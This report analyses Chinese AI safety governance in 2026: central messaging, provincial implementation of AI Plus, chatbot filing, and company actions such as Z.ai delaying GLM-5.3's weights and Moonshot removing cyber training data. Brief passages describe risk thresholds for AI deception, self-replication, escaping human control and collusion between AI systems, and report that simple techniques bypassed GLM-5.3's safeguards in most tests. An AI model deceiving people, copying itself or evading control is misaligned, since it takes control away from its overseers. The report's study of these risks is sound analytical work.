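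Hu Xijin is a former editor of Global Times who now comments in a personal capacity. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Turn an AI Slowdown into a Cage for China"), Hu (2026) wrote that he believed Amodei did want to reduce the risks, but also wanted to hold China back. He called it nonsense to say that China's open models were more likely than closed American ones to get out of control. TC260 took the risks of open models more seriously in the Framework it released the same day, so Hu's view of those risks should not be read as Beijing's.

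### Did they contradict each other?

Some foreign reports treated all this as two messages from one speaker. Rao (2026) put the contrast in the headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, and Mint wrote of "competing messages".

These writers were fairly consistent on policy. None wanted China to slow down, and all who discussed American technology controls opposed them. Chen's fourth risk covers the same kind of restrictions that Global Times attacked, and Bloomberg thought it echoed Xi's July complaint about stretching national security too far. These positions are compatible with believing that AI is dangerous, since a government can believe that and still reject a remedy that would leave it permanently behind.

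The tone is harder to reconcile. Guo condemned threat narratives one day after a Chinese minister had named two American models as threats and called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry. Chen and TC260 also differed over which danger comes first. Chen worried mainly about enemies who use AI against the Party, while TC260 gave much more space to systems that stop obeying their users. An official who could fund only one new programme would have to choose between a centre that detects deepfakes and one that tests whether agents stop when told to.

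Chen's article does not appear to be a reply to Amodei. Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and Chen didn't mention the calls for a slowdown. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the article was also in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. If the magazine comes out monthly, that would normally be the August issue, so Chen probably finished writing before Amodei published.

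Editors could still have chosen the day it went online. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, saw the article as a red line drawn before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI safety. In his view, Beijing was telling foreign rivals and its own companies that it would never trade political security or control of data for an international safety agreement. His reading fits what Chen wrote, but Chen didn't mention a negotiation, and the article would have served his ministry's purposes at home even without planned talks.

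### Can newspapers predict policy?

Once a policy exists, it is easy to find an earlier article that seems to foreshadow it. For example, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI in October 2026. In hindsight, Chen's demand in September that China "ensure independent control of key core technologies" (AFP's translation) might seem like a hint.

Other articles pointed the opposite way. On 8 July, Hu Dingkun responded in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, to an American congressman who had called China the "super villain" of AI. Hu wrote that Chinese models were equally open to every country and that China had never restricted anyone's use of them. He accused the United States of using "safety" as a pretext for limiting foreigners' access to its best models. In October, the Commerce Ministry gave safety as a reason for its own proposed controls.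 Hu may have described Chinese practice accurately when he wrote, but his article would have been a poor guide to what the ministry later proposed.

In *Reading China* (2018), Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong introduced the Policy Change Index to try to remove this kind of hindsight from the analysis. Using the full text of People's Daily, they trained a neural network for each quarter on articles from the preceding years to judge, from the text alone, whether the editors had put an article on the front page. They then tested it on the new quarter's articles. If the editors' priorities hadn't changed, the network should do about as well as before.

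The index is the size of the gap between the two results. Suppose the network scores 0.80 on unseen articles from the earlier years and 0.78 on the new quarter. The gap of 0.02 suggests little has changed. If the second score is 0.60, the gap is 0.20, and the editors have probably started to put different subjects on the front page. Chan and Zhong calculated the index from 1951 to 2018 and reported that it rose ahead of major turning points such as the Great Leap Forward in 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978.

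No one has to specify which topics matter to the network, so an analyst can't pick convenient articles. But a high value shows only that priorities have changed. To find out how, someone still has to read the articles the network got wrong. Large turning points are rare, so there are few cases to test the index on, and its designers already knew when those had happened. If the index rises and no reform follows, the rise could be a false alarm or reflect a change that the Party never announced.

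The index would also be a poor measure of changes in AI safety coverage, because it covers every subject in the newspaper and a change in a few articles on AI would hardly affect it. Placement also depends on unrelated events. On 11 March 2026, People's Daily carried an account of AI governance by Miao Wei, a former industry minister. But the funeral of Song Ping, a Party elder, was on the front page and his obituary filled all of page 4, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). This left less space for other articles that day, regardless of what the leadership thought of AI.

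Any forecasting method also has to do better than always predicting the most common outcome. Chang and colleagues applied their classifier to AI directives and found 1,147 cases under Xi in which a later directive broadened an earlier policy, and 86 in which it narrowed one. If 18 complete reversals are left out, predicting "broader" every time would have been right 93% of the time. Warnings in Party newspapers are therefore useful for forecasting only if they help identify the 7% of cases in which policy narrowed.

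Most strong language in these newspapers wouldn't help readers predict what a ministry will do next, because officials use it all the time. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that in April Guo called American accusations about AI intellectual property "utterly groundless". In September one of the experts in Global Times called Amodei's claims "groundless" too. Readers can infer little from the word except that someone has criticised China.

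A minister's specific proposals are easier to check. Chen asked for an AI safety supervision platform and regular guides to risk prevention. If his ministry ends up running the platform, his article will look like an early move in a successful bid for authority. If the CAC runs it and uses it to test whether agents obey their users, his list of risks will have been a poor guide to what the government would build.

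## How do provinces and cities act on central statements about AI?

The AI supervision platform that Chen Yixin proposed in September 2026 would depend on officials far from Beijing. Below the central government are 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures, 2,853 counties and more than 40,000 townships, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025). Most of the policies that local governments carry out began as local initiatives. A policy that starts in Beijing first appears in a national plan, work report or directive. A local government that adopts it writes it into its own plan and lists the results in its yearly work report. Most central directives let local officials decide whether and when to take part.

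The State Council (2025) published its opinions on the AI Plus campaign on 26 August 2025 and addressed them to every provincial government and ministry. Hunan, in central China, followed on 27 October with *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025). Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) ("Action Plan to Promote AI Plus in Chongqing") on 13 December.

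Chongqing's plan gives specific officials and agencies responsibility for acting on a national slogan. The city's executive vice-mayor chairs a coordinating group, and the municipal planning commission runs its office. The plan names agencies for each task, and these agencies are to write more detailed plans for their own fields. The finance bureau is to coordinate funding, though the plan gives no sums. The city also encourages its districts to add their own policies.

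One clause of the plan gives managers of city-owned companies a reason to spend on AI. When the city appraises these companies, it will count AI spending booked as research costs as profit. A bus company that earned 90 million yuan after spending 10 million on AI research would be judged as if it had earned 100 million. The plan has no similar reward for spending on safety.

Local governments accounted for 59% of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48% in 2007–2011, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. They prefer paying companies to giving them orders. Cheng (2025) finds that when local governments act as regulators, they rely on financial support to bring AI companies into line with Beijing's aims. A city could subsidise model testing as it does computing power, but its officials would need a reason to.

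### What gets an official promoted

Luo and colleagues looked for such reasons in 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports. They identified 115,679 separate policies between 2004 and 2020 and traced where each began and how it spread. They then scored prefecture leaders on innovation, meaning how much a leader started policies that others took up, and on compliance, meaning how readily a leader adopted policies from Beijing.

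Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2% more likely to win promotion, and compliance made no difference. After 2013, with Xi in power, innovation stopped helping, and a compliance score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of promotion by 7.8%. These results hold after allowing for local economic growth, which also helps an official's career, though less than it used to. They are correlations, so compliant officials may also have had better patrons. But officials can see who gets promoted, and their behaviour shifted towards compliance, as one would expect.

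A typical central policy used to reach about ten prefectures within three years. After 2013 such a policy reached nearly three times as many, while policies that began locally still reached only about five. The wording of local documents also became roughly twice as similar to Beijing's, even when Luo and colleagues removed generic slogans and compared only the substance.

Their data end in 2020 and cover every field of policy, so they can't show how officials treat AI safety. They suggest that officials will favour tasks where compliance is easy to see. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. Chongqing promised to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027. An official can report an adoption rate to Beijing and compare it with the national target. The State Council also asked for the prevention of "risks arising from black-box" models, but progress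 on this is much harder to report because nobody has said how to measure it.

Local officials weigh blame as well as reward. In dangerous industries such as mining, too many deaths can keep a Chinese official from being promoted. Chongqing's AI plan sets no comparable limit on AI incidents. The State Council also told local governments to improve "fault tolerance" for AI applications, which gives officials some protection if a project fails, though it may not protect them after a serious accident. Political scientists have long noticed that China's local pilot schemes help the central government avoid blame. One of them, Sebastian Heilmann, wrote that local governments provide "welcome scapegoats in cases of failure".

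Rivalry can also stop a good idea from spreading. Luo and colleagues found that prefectures copy each other less when their leaders have similar careers and so compete for the same promotions. Beijing, for example, rejected Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates. If one city developed a good test for AI agents, the city best placed to copy it might be the least willing to do so, unless the central government adopted the test first.

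### Did Beijing lead or follow?

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that provincial AI plans came before the 2017 national plan, although many foreign analysts described the national plan as a command that provinces carried out. Fourteen provinces announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and all fourteen issued more after the State Council published its own. Many of the later plans continued or lightly revised the earlier ones. By presenting an existing project as a response to Beijing, a province could seek central support for something it already meant to do.

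In Zeng's account, Beijing kept the slogan "develop AI" vague so that it could cover many local interests. Provinces then used tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to compete for the same companies, investors and engineers. At least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences in 2018, and they competed for the same few celebrity entrepreneurs as speakers.

Provincial targets are the clearest evidence of poor coordination. Eleven provincial-level governments set targets for their core AI industries in 2020 that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the State Council's national target of 150 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target by reaching their own. One widely cited estimate put the whole industry at only 57 billion in 2019. Local leaders trying to impress the centre could easily have produced these numbers, but a central planner dividing up a national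 target wouldn't have.

The dates of the early plans are weaker evidence. Zeng's example of an early provincial plan is Guangdong's February 2016 programme for "intelligent manufacturing", which, judging by its title, was as much about factories as about AI. Four central bodies also put forward a three-year AI plan in May 2016, so some of that year's provincial plans may have been responses to it. Nesta gives the centre more credit, describing the 2017 plan as a "lead geese effect" that spurred more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Both accounts can be partly right, because a province already interested in AI would have responded quickly to a central plan.

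Other evidence supports Zeng's general picture. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, reports that local governments began piloting projects on general AI in 2020, three years before the Politburo told officials to value it. A state-media commentator, Lin (2025), contrasts China's "distributed" AI development with aerospace and high-speed rail, which relied on top-down project management. Research summarised by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore found that local governments in China and the United States were adopting similar AI policies even as their national governments moved apart, which suggests that Chinese cities were not simply carrying out orders.

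By 2025, though, the fact that a local policy predated the central one was no longer good evidence that the local government had led. In January, seven months before the State Council's AI Plus text, the Bao'an District Government's *宝安区关于打造人工智能创新应用集聚区的行动方案（2025—2026年）* (2025) promised to carry out AI Plus in one district of Shenzhen. Bao'an was early for a local government, but it was following Beijing. The premier had used the phrase in his March 2024 work report, and the district's plan cites the Third Plenum and AI instructions from the national, provincial and city governments.

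Local governments have continued to set ambitious targets. Bao'an wants more than 600 AI companies and an industry worth 55 billion yuan by 2026. The whole province of Guangdong, which contains Bao'an, had aimed for a core AI industry of 50 billion yuan by 2020. In March 2025 Xuchang, a much less well-known city in Henan province, set a goal of more than 50 billion yuan for its AI and related industries by 2030. The definitions vary, so the figures can't be added together, but governments well below the provincial level now compete over AI.

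Zeng's argument is about industry and doesn't apply easily to safety. Provinces moved to promote AI before Beijing did because AI companies bring growth and tax revenue. A city that tests models for dangerous behaviour pays for all of the testing, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Local officials therefore have less reason to start such work unless Beijing asks for it, and it did not ask in the years when they were writing their first AI plans. The Carnegie Endowment says both levels of government invested heavily in AI during that period and regulated it very little.

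Shanghai and Shenzhen are partial exceptions. Each passed a local regulation on AI that took effect in the autumn of 2022. Both regulations are mainly for promoting the industry, as their titles indicate, but they treat high-risk AI more strictly than the rest. Shenzhen requires high-risk uses to be assessed in advance. Shanghai keeps a list of high-risk products and services and reviews whether they comply. For lower-risk AI, both cities rely mostly on disclosure beforehand and checks afterwards, which lets companies experiment.

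In its AI Plus text, the State Council also favours a flexible, tiered approach to governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. This looks a little like the process that Luo and colleagues describe, in which the central government watches a local policy and then adopts it nationally. But it is weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from a local policy, because European legislators had been debating tiers of AI risk since 2021 and so other models were available.

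### How often provinces change their AI policies

Chang and colleagues tried to measure how much policy provinces make and how much they repeat. They compare an earlier and a later "directive", their term for a single paragraph of policy. If the two belong to different programmes, the pair is classed as "irrelevant", even if the wording is nearly identical, as when two cities each regulate their own gas supply. If they belong to the same programme, the later directive may continue the earlier policy, broaden it, narrow it or reverse it.

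Chang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 pairs that experts had labelled by hand. They then ran it on 66,053 pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024, drawn from a collection of about five million documents, most of them provincial or prefectural.

Labelling the pairs is hard even for people. When a second expert relabelled 119 of them, the two coders chose the same label 75.6% of the time. Their agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.527. The trained model scored 0.524 against the original labels, so it did about as well as a person. But most of the coders' agreement was about which pairs were irrelevant. In the 20 cases where both thought a policy had been continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which only seven times.

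When an earlier policy was paired with a later directive, the directive changed the policy in 9.7% of national pairs, 7.6% of ministerial pairs and 1.6% of provincial pairs. Among provinces with at least 300 pairs, the share ranged from 15.5% in Anhui to 0.5% in Jilin. These figures alone don't show that Beijing makes AI policy and the provinces repeat it.

Much of the gap comes from irrelevant pairs, which can't show a change of policy. The model classified 84.3% of central pairs and 93.7% of provincial pairs as irrelevant. The table shows the figures recalculated for related pairs only. "Central" combines the national and ministerial pairs, and the counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

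| | Central | Provincial |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,675 | 62,378 |
| Related pairs | about 580 | about 3,930 |
| Pairs in which policy changed | about 290 | about 1,000 |
| Changed, as a share of all pairs | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Changed, as a share of related pairs | about 50% | about 25% |

Central directives changed policy about five times as often as provincial ones across all pairs, and about twice as often among related pairs. Provinces did more than repeat themselves, however, changing something about a quarter of the time when they returned to a subject.

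Jilin, a north-eastern province with a small AI industry, supplies 17,112 of the provincial pairs, or more than a quarter. Without it, the provincial share would rise from 1.6% to about 2%. Anhui's 15.5% is about 74 changes out of 477 pairs, and Jilin's 0.5% is about 86 out of 17,112. Jilin therefore made about as many policy changes as Anhui, but it has many more unrelated pairs. The published figures don't include the number of related pairs in each province, so nobody can correct the provincial ranking in the same way.

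Small errors by the model could also matter a good deal. If it wrongly detected a change in just 1% of the irrelevant provincial pairs, it would produce about 580 false changes, more than half of all the changes it detected. Chang and colleagues read ten of the model's more confident detections from a separate set of recent documents and judged eight correct. This is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to rule out a 1% error rate among irrelevant pairs.

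The study also doesn't measure whether provinces follow central policy. Many of the pairs come from successive documents by the same agency, so a province that ignored a new central policy and reissued its old plan would look very consistent.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that China's AI policy has not steadily tightened in the way Western media often suggest. Under Xi, the model found about thirteen times as many cases of broadening as of narrowing, but a long run of stricter rules could produce the same result. They define "broadening" to include more obligations and greater stringency, and "narrowing" to include relaxed obligations. In one of their training examples, Guangdong stopped charging a steel mill and some other companies a special electricity price. This made life easier for the companies, and the coders labelled it a narrowing. By the same rule, an order that added new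 safety duties for chatbots would count as broadening.

Their figures cover all AI policy, most of which is presumably about industry, research and public services. They stop in 2024, before Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and before AI Plus. One has to read the provinces' plans to see how they acted on those.

### What Chongqing kept and what it left out

Chongqing's general principles follow Beijing's closely. In the Chinese original of the AI Plus opinions, the State Council lists five principles as four-character phrases. Chongqing repeated three of them exactly, including the last, "safe and controllable" (安全可控). It replaced the phrase about tailoring policy to each sector with one about letting applications lead. This small change fits the city's promise to reach the adoption target early.

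The table compares what Chongqing adopted with six safety tasks in the State Council's text and the three systems Xi asked for in April 2025. It includes the use of AI to keep public order because both governments also classify that as *anquan*.

| Central task | Chongqing's version | Agencies named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build security capabilities for algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications | A platform to test large models and agents; encouragement for companies to monitor data risks | Cyberspace office, big-data bureau | Partly made specific |
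| Prevent risks from black-box models | None | None | Dropped |
| Improve security assessment and filing | Safety evaluation standards, but nothing on filing | Cyberspace office, big-data bureau | Half kept |
| Govern AI in tiers | A "graded and classified" management system | Cyberspace office, big-data bureau | Copied |
| Improve laws and codes of ethics | Academic research on AI ethics, safety risks and governance | Justice bureau, social-science federation | Reduced to research |
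| Use AI for policing, disaster relief and online control | AI for fraud prevention, face recognition, emergencies and finding banned content | Police, emergency bureau, cyberspace office | Made specific |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI (Xi) | Monitoring of data flaws and privacy leaks | Cyberspace office, big-data bureau | Mostly dropped |

Chongqing assigned named agencies at least part of five of the State Council's six tasks and left out the sixth. That is more than might be expected from a plan devoted to spreading AI. The testing platform goes beyond the general sentence about security, which the city could have simply copied.

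Chongqing's plan is most specific about using AI for policing and public safety, where it lists several applications and assigns work to the police. It is much vaguer about what to do if AI itself fails. The plan includes early warning of online risks and an emergency-management system, but both use AI as a tool, and the published text doesn't make anyone responsible for responding when a model goes wrong. That text is marked as abridged, so the city may have left some measures out of the public version. Districts and companies that rely on that version wouldn't know about them.

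Guangdong similarly treated safety as a market for AI products in its April 2025 list of AI Plus applications. Officials sorted 30 kinds of application into four fields: manufacturing, education, health care and *anquan* (safety). The list wasn't meant to regulate AI, so it isn't evidence that Guangdong ignored the risks. But a local official could work on "AI and safety" under this heading without examining any AI models.

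Under AI Plus, Hunan's provincial government aims to have an industry worth more than 120 billion yuan, about 50 specialised industry models and some 200 typical applications by 2027. It chose these targets itself, since the State Council had set no national figure for any of them. Its priorities include manufacturing and culture.

Chongqing gives safety a more visible place in its later AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which it issued in July 2026 for the new five-year period. By 2030 the city wants core industries worth more than 250 billion yuan, adoption above 90%, and a safety governance system and regulatory framework that are "basically sound" (基本健全). Inspectors can check the industry and adoption figures, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as a basically sound system.

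A draft by the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission, the city's planning agency, gave a chapter to keeping AI safe and controllable. It covered legal rules, risk prevention from development to use, and different levels of supervision. The chapter took up about four of the draft's more than sixty pages, while applications took up about fifteen. In December 2025 the equivalent passage had been one paragraph. The passage grew after Xi's January speech on technology getting out of control, but longer plans have room for more on every topic, so the length alone doesn't show that he caused it.

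Catastrophic risks are especially easy for a province to leave out of its plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these risks entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. A provincial plan could therefore include every binding duty from Beijing without mentioning catastrophic risk.

Beijing sometimes restrains local governments directly. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The two bodies encouraged governments at every level to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but told lower levels to share the systems of those above them and not to adopt models carelessly. A county that set up its own chatbot to appear modern would now be going against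 central advice. Central regulators later had to intervene again over OpenClaw, an AI agent that local governments had adopted and in some cases subsidised.

### Filing as local work

Provincial officials have a regular role in AI safety through the registration of public chatbots. The Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023 according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), require registration for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) gives forums and blogs as examples of services that could sway public opinion.

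A company first applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits its security self-assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, using the pass marks in TC260's standard. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and makes the final decision.

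If an app is built on a model that has already been through this process, its maker can register with the provincial office, and Beijing doesn't repeat the full review. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Local offices registered another 105 apps in 2024. These numbers are old, but they show that provinces were already handling a good share of the cases on their own.

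Because Beijing has the final say, provinces can't attract AI companies by promising to approve any chatbot they make, though this kind of competition is common elsewhere in Chinese industrial policy. They can still outbid each other with subsidies. They could also be more lenient with apps that need only local registration, but an official who let through an app that insulted the leadership would have to answer to Beijing, while one who delayed it by a month would probably face only complaints from the company.

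That fear should make provincial offices careful about political content, but it gives them little reason to look for frontier risks, because the standard they check against doesn't include any. The State Council's call in AI Plus to "optimize" assessment and filing could mean approving applications faster or examining them more thoroughly. A province trying to meet an adoption target would prefer faster approval.

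### Local safety institutes

A few cities have paid for work that filing doesn't cover. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 with the city government's support. Shanghai backs Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both cities have large AI companies and leading universities, so they can find people to do the research. They also have national ambitions in AI, and a respected safety institute can bring a city prestige as well as knowledge.

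Such institutes have more freedom than a filing office because their researchers can study deception or loss of control before any standard requires it. The central government can then use the results. But the institutes usually can't order a company to change a model or delay its release, so their influence depends on whether companies and regulators act on their findings.

Chongqing's planned testing platform is more modest. The cyberspace office and the big-data bureau share responsibility for it, and the city's AI Plus plan sets no budget or opening date. The plan calls for "promoting" the platform's construction, which an official could satisfy with a feasibility study. The city was much more precise about the computing power it wanted, naming data centres in its own territory and a second base in Xinjiang, in the far west.

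Funding for this kind of work may depend on who is in charge. Luo and colleagues found that when a prefecture's leader leaves, policies that began there spread 41.6% more slowly, even though the policies haven't changed. They think officials promote their own policies while they can claim the credit, and that successors have less reason to do so. A safety institute takes years to develop its staff and tests, often longer than the official who opened it stays in the job.

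## How have Chinese AI companies responded?

Much of what Chinese AI companies have done about safety was required by binding rules. Many companies have also signed a voluntary pledge promoted by a state think tank, and a few have done more than the rules or the pledge require.

A company may obey a rule it thinks is pointless, but if it delays a model without being ordered to, it must have its own reason, such as worry about the model, a wish to stay on good terms with officials, or a plan to sell more subscriptions first.

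### A rule that removed a feature

China's measures on human-like AI services, which include the ban on virtual partners for minors, took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post.

The rule is almost certainly why both companies withdrew these agents. They had chosen to offer them, and neither had an obvious commercial reason to remove them that month. Removing them may have been easier than complying, since a company can check the characters its own staff design but would struggle to check every character its users invent.

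These measures deal with how a chatbot affects the person talking to it, so complying with them does not address attack code or agents that ignore instructions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month. They report that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and already find the rules burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Laboratories that see safety this way will meet the requirements regulators check but probably do little more.

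### A pledge without public checks

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, promotes the commitments with an industry alliance. The first five cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models. In the sixth, which mentions agents and AI in robots, the companies promised to advance research on frontier AI safety.

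CAICT and its partners released a revised version in July 2025. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now includes "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Preventing a risk is a bigger promise than researching it, but the new text doesn't define the frontier risks and no longer mentions agents and robots, so it is harder to tell what would break the promise. The revision also adds a seventh commitment, to take part in international discussions on safety.

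Five companies joined the pledge's original 17 signatories. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models.

CAICT and the alliance also opened a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to meet the commitments. Concordia AI called the summaries fairly generic and said they don't show in detail what any one company does. The China AI Safety and Development Association presented the revised pledge, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association did not appear to have a structure for testing frontier models independently.

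CAICT already tests Chinese companies' models, so it has the means to check whether the companies keep their promises. It could publish each company's results beside its promises, but that might discourage companies from signing.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a guide for companies developing general-purpose models. It covers how to identify severe risks, set thresholds, test the model, reduce the risks and decide who is responsible.

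The thresholds come in pairs, with a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as a limit that a model should not cross. For self-replication, a developer might draw the yellow line where a model can complete some of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer, and the red line where it can complete all of them without help. The developer then knows before the test which result calls for more safeguards and which should stop a release, so staff don't have to argue about what a bad result means while under commercial pressure to release the model.

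The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. None of these has its own entry among the 31 risks in the national standard for chatbots. In a companion report, the laboratory tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed either kind of line.

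This is the most detailed Chinese work on when a developer should stop, but companies are free to ignore it.

Individuals at companies have sometimes gone further than their employers. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists in July 2025, though this didn't commit StepFun to anything. The scientists warned that advanced AI might deceive people and escape human control, and they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

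DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for frontier risks but has not published the results. If the report is right, the company thought the risks were worth some of its engineers' time. Publicity is a less likely motive, because secret tests can't improve a company's reputation unless they leak. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were or whether a bad result would have delayed a model.

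### Z.ai holds back a model's weights

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 through its own coding products and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety evaluation and hardening, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The weights appeared on 28 August. In the document that accompanies the model, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected.

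Z.ai reported the largest gains in the most dangerous skills. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws, rose from 77.2 for the previous version to 84.5. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit them, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay itself was not so unusual. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model during that time, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such a delay also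 has a commercial use, since customers have to buy access from the developer until other companies can host the model.

Two weeks is a short time to prepare for a model like this. Z.ai said a campaign with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. By the launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 findings and was keeping thousands more confidential while it notified the projects. Many of these flaws were probably still unpatched when the weights came out, and attackers could then use the model to look for them.

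Z.ai also said that it screens risky requests, monitors the model while it works, and has trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and may be able to train away the refusals. Under the licence, some large companies that host the model for others must pass a security review by Z.ai, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). That requirement would not stop a criminal group from running the model on its own servers.

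Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They published the paper through Anthropic, which has an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed.

Officials may have influenced the delay. According to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release. Z.ai therefore had a good reason, five weeks later, to show that it could publish a powerful model responsibly.

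The model's capability is an equally plausible reason for the delay. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's previous model was already almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws and the ministry's meeting both came before the delay, so the dates don't show which mattered more.

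### Moonshot leaves out hacking data

On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used in later training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

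This protection stays in the weights when someone downloads them. A user can quickly switch off a filter, but to restore missing skills they would have to collect suitable data and train a very large model on it. Some attackers could do this, though it is expensive and takes expertise.

The safety measures appear to have had a modest effect. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without them. It therefore failed about twice as often, but it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the results.

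The promise also depends on what rivals do. If another company publishes the weights of a model that is better at hacking, the "absolute frontier" moves, and Moonshot could release a more dangerous model without breaking its promise.

Moonshot made its announcement eight days after the Commerce Ministry proposed the export controls. The published draft can't have caused the filtering, because a company has to remove data before training on it, and training a model of this size takes longer than eight days. But Moonshot may have known about the controls in advance. In published answers to journalists, the ministry said it had consulted major companies before releasing the draft. An account linked to the state broadcaster said the drafting took place in the first half of the year. Neither the ministry nor the account named Moonshot as one of the companies consulted.

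After Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of training it on output from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. They also suggested restricting access to Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Limits on hacking might reassure foreign customers or legislators who are deciding whether to allow Chinese models, though they would not address the accusation of copying.

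Moonshot needs foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign demand. Scientific American explains that Moonshot can keep selling access and subscriptions after others host its models. Publishing weights also helps a company that lacks the chips to serve every user itself. Moonshot therefore has a commercial reason to keep its weights public and to make foreigners less afraid of its models.

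### ByteDance creates a safety department

Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, told its staff by email that it was creating a department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, reported on 13 October that Yan Lin would run the department and report directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Seed moved its Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff into it. The department's work includes making agents safer and preparing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

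ByteDance's Seed plans to hire ten safety researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing power may matter more than the number of hires. Several people in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing.

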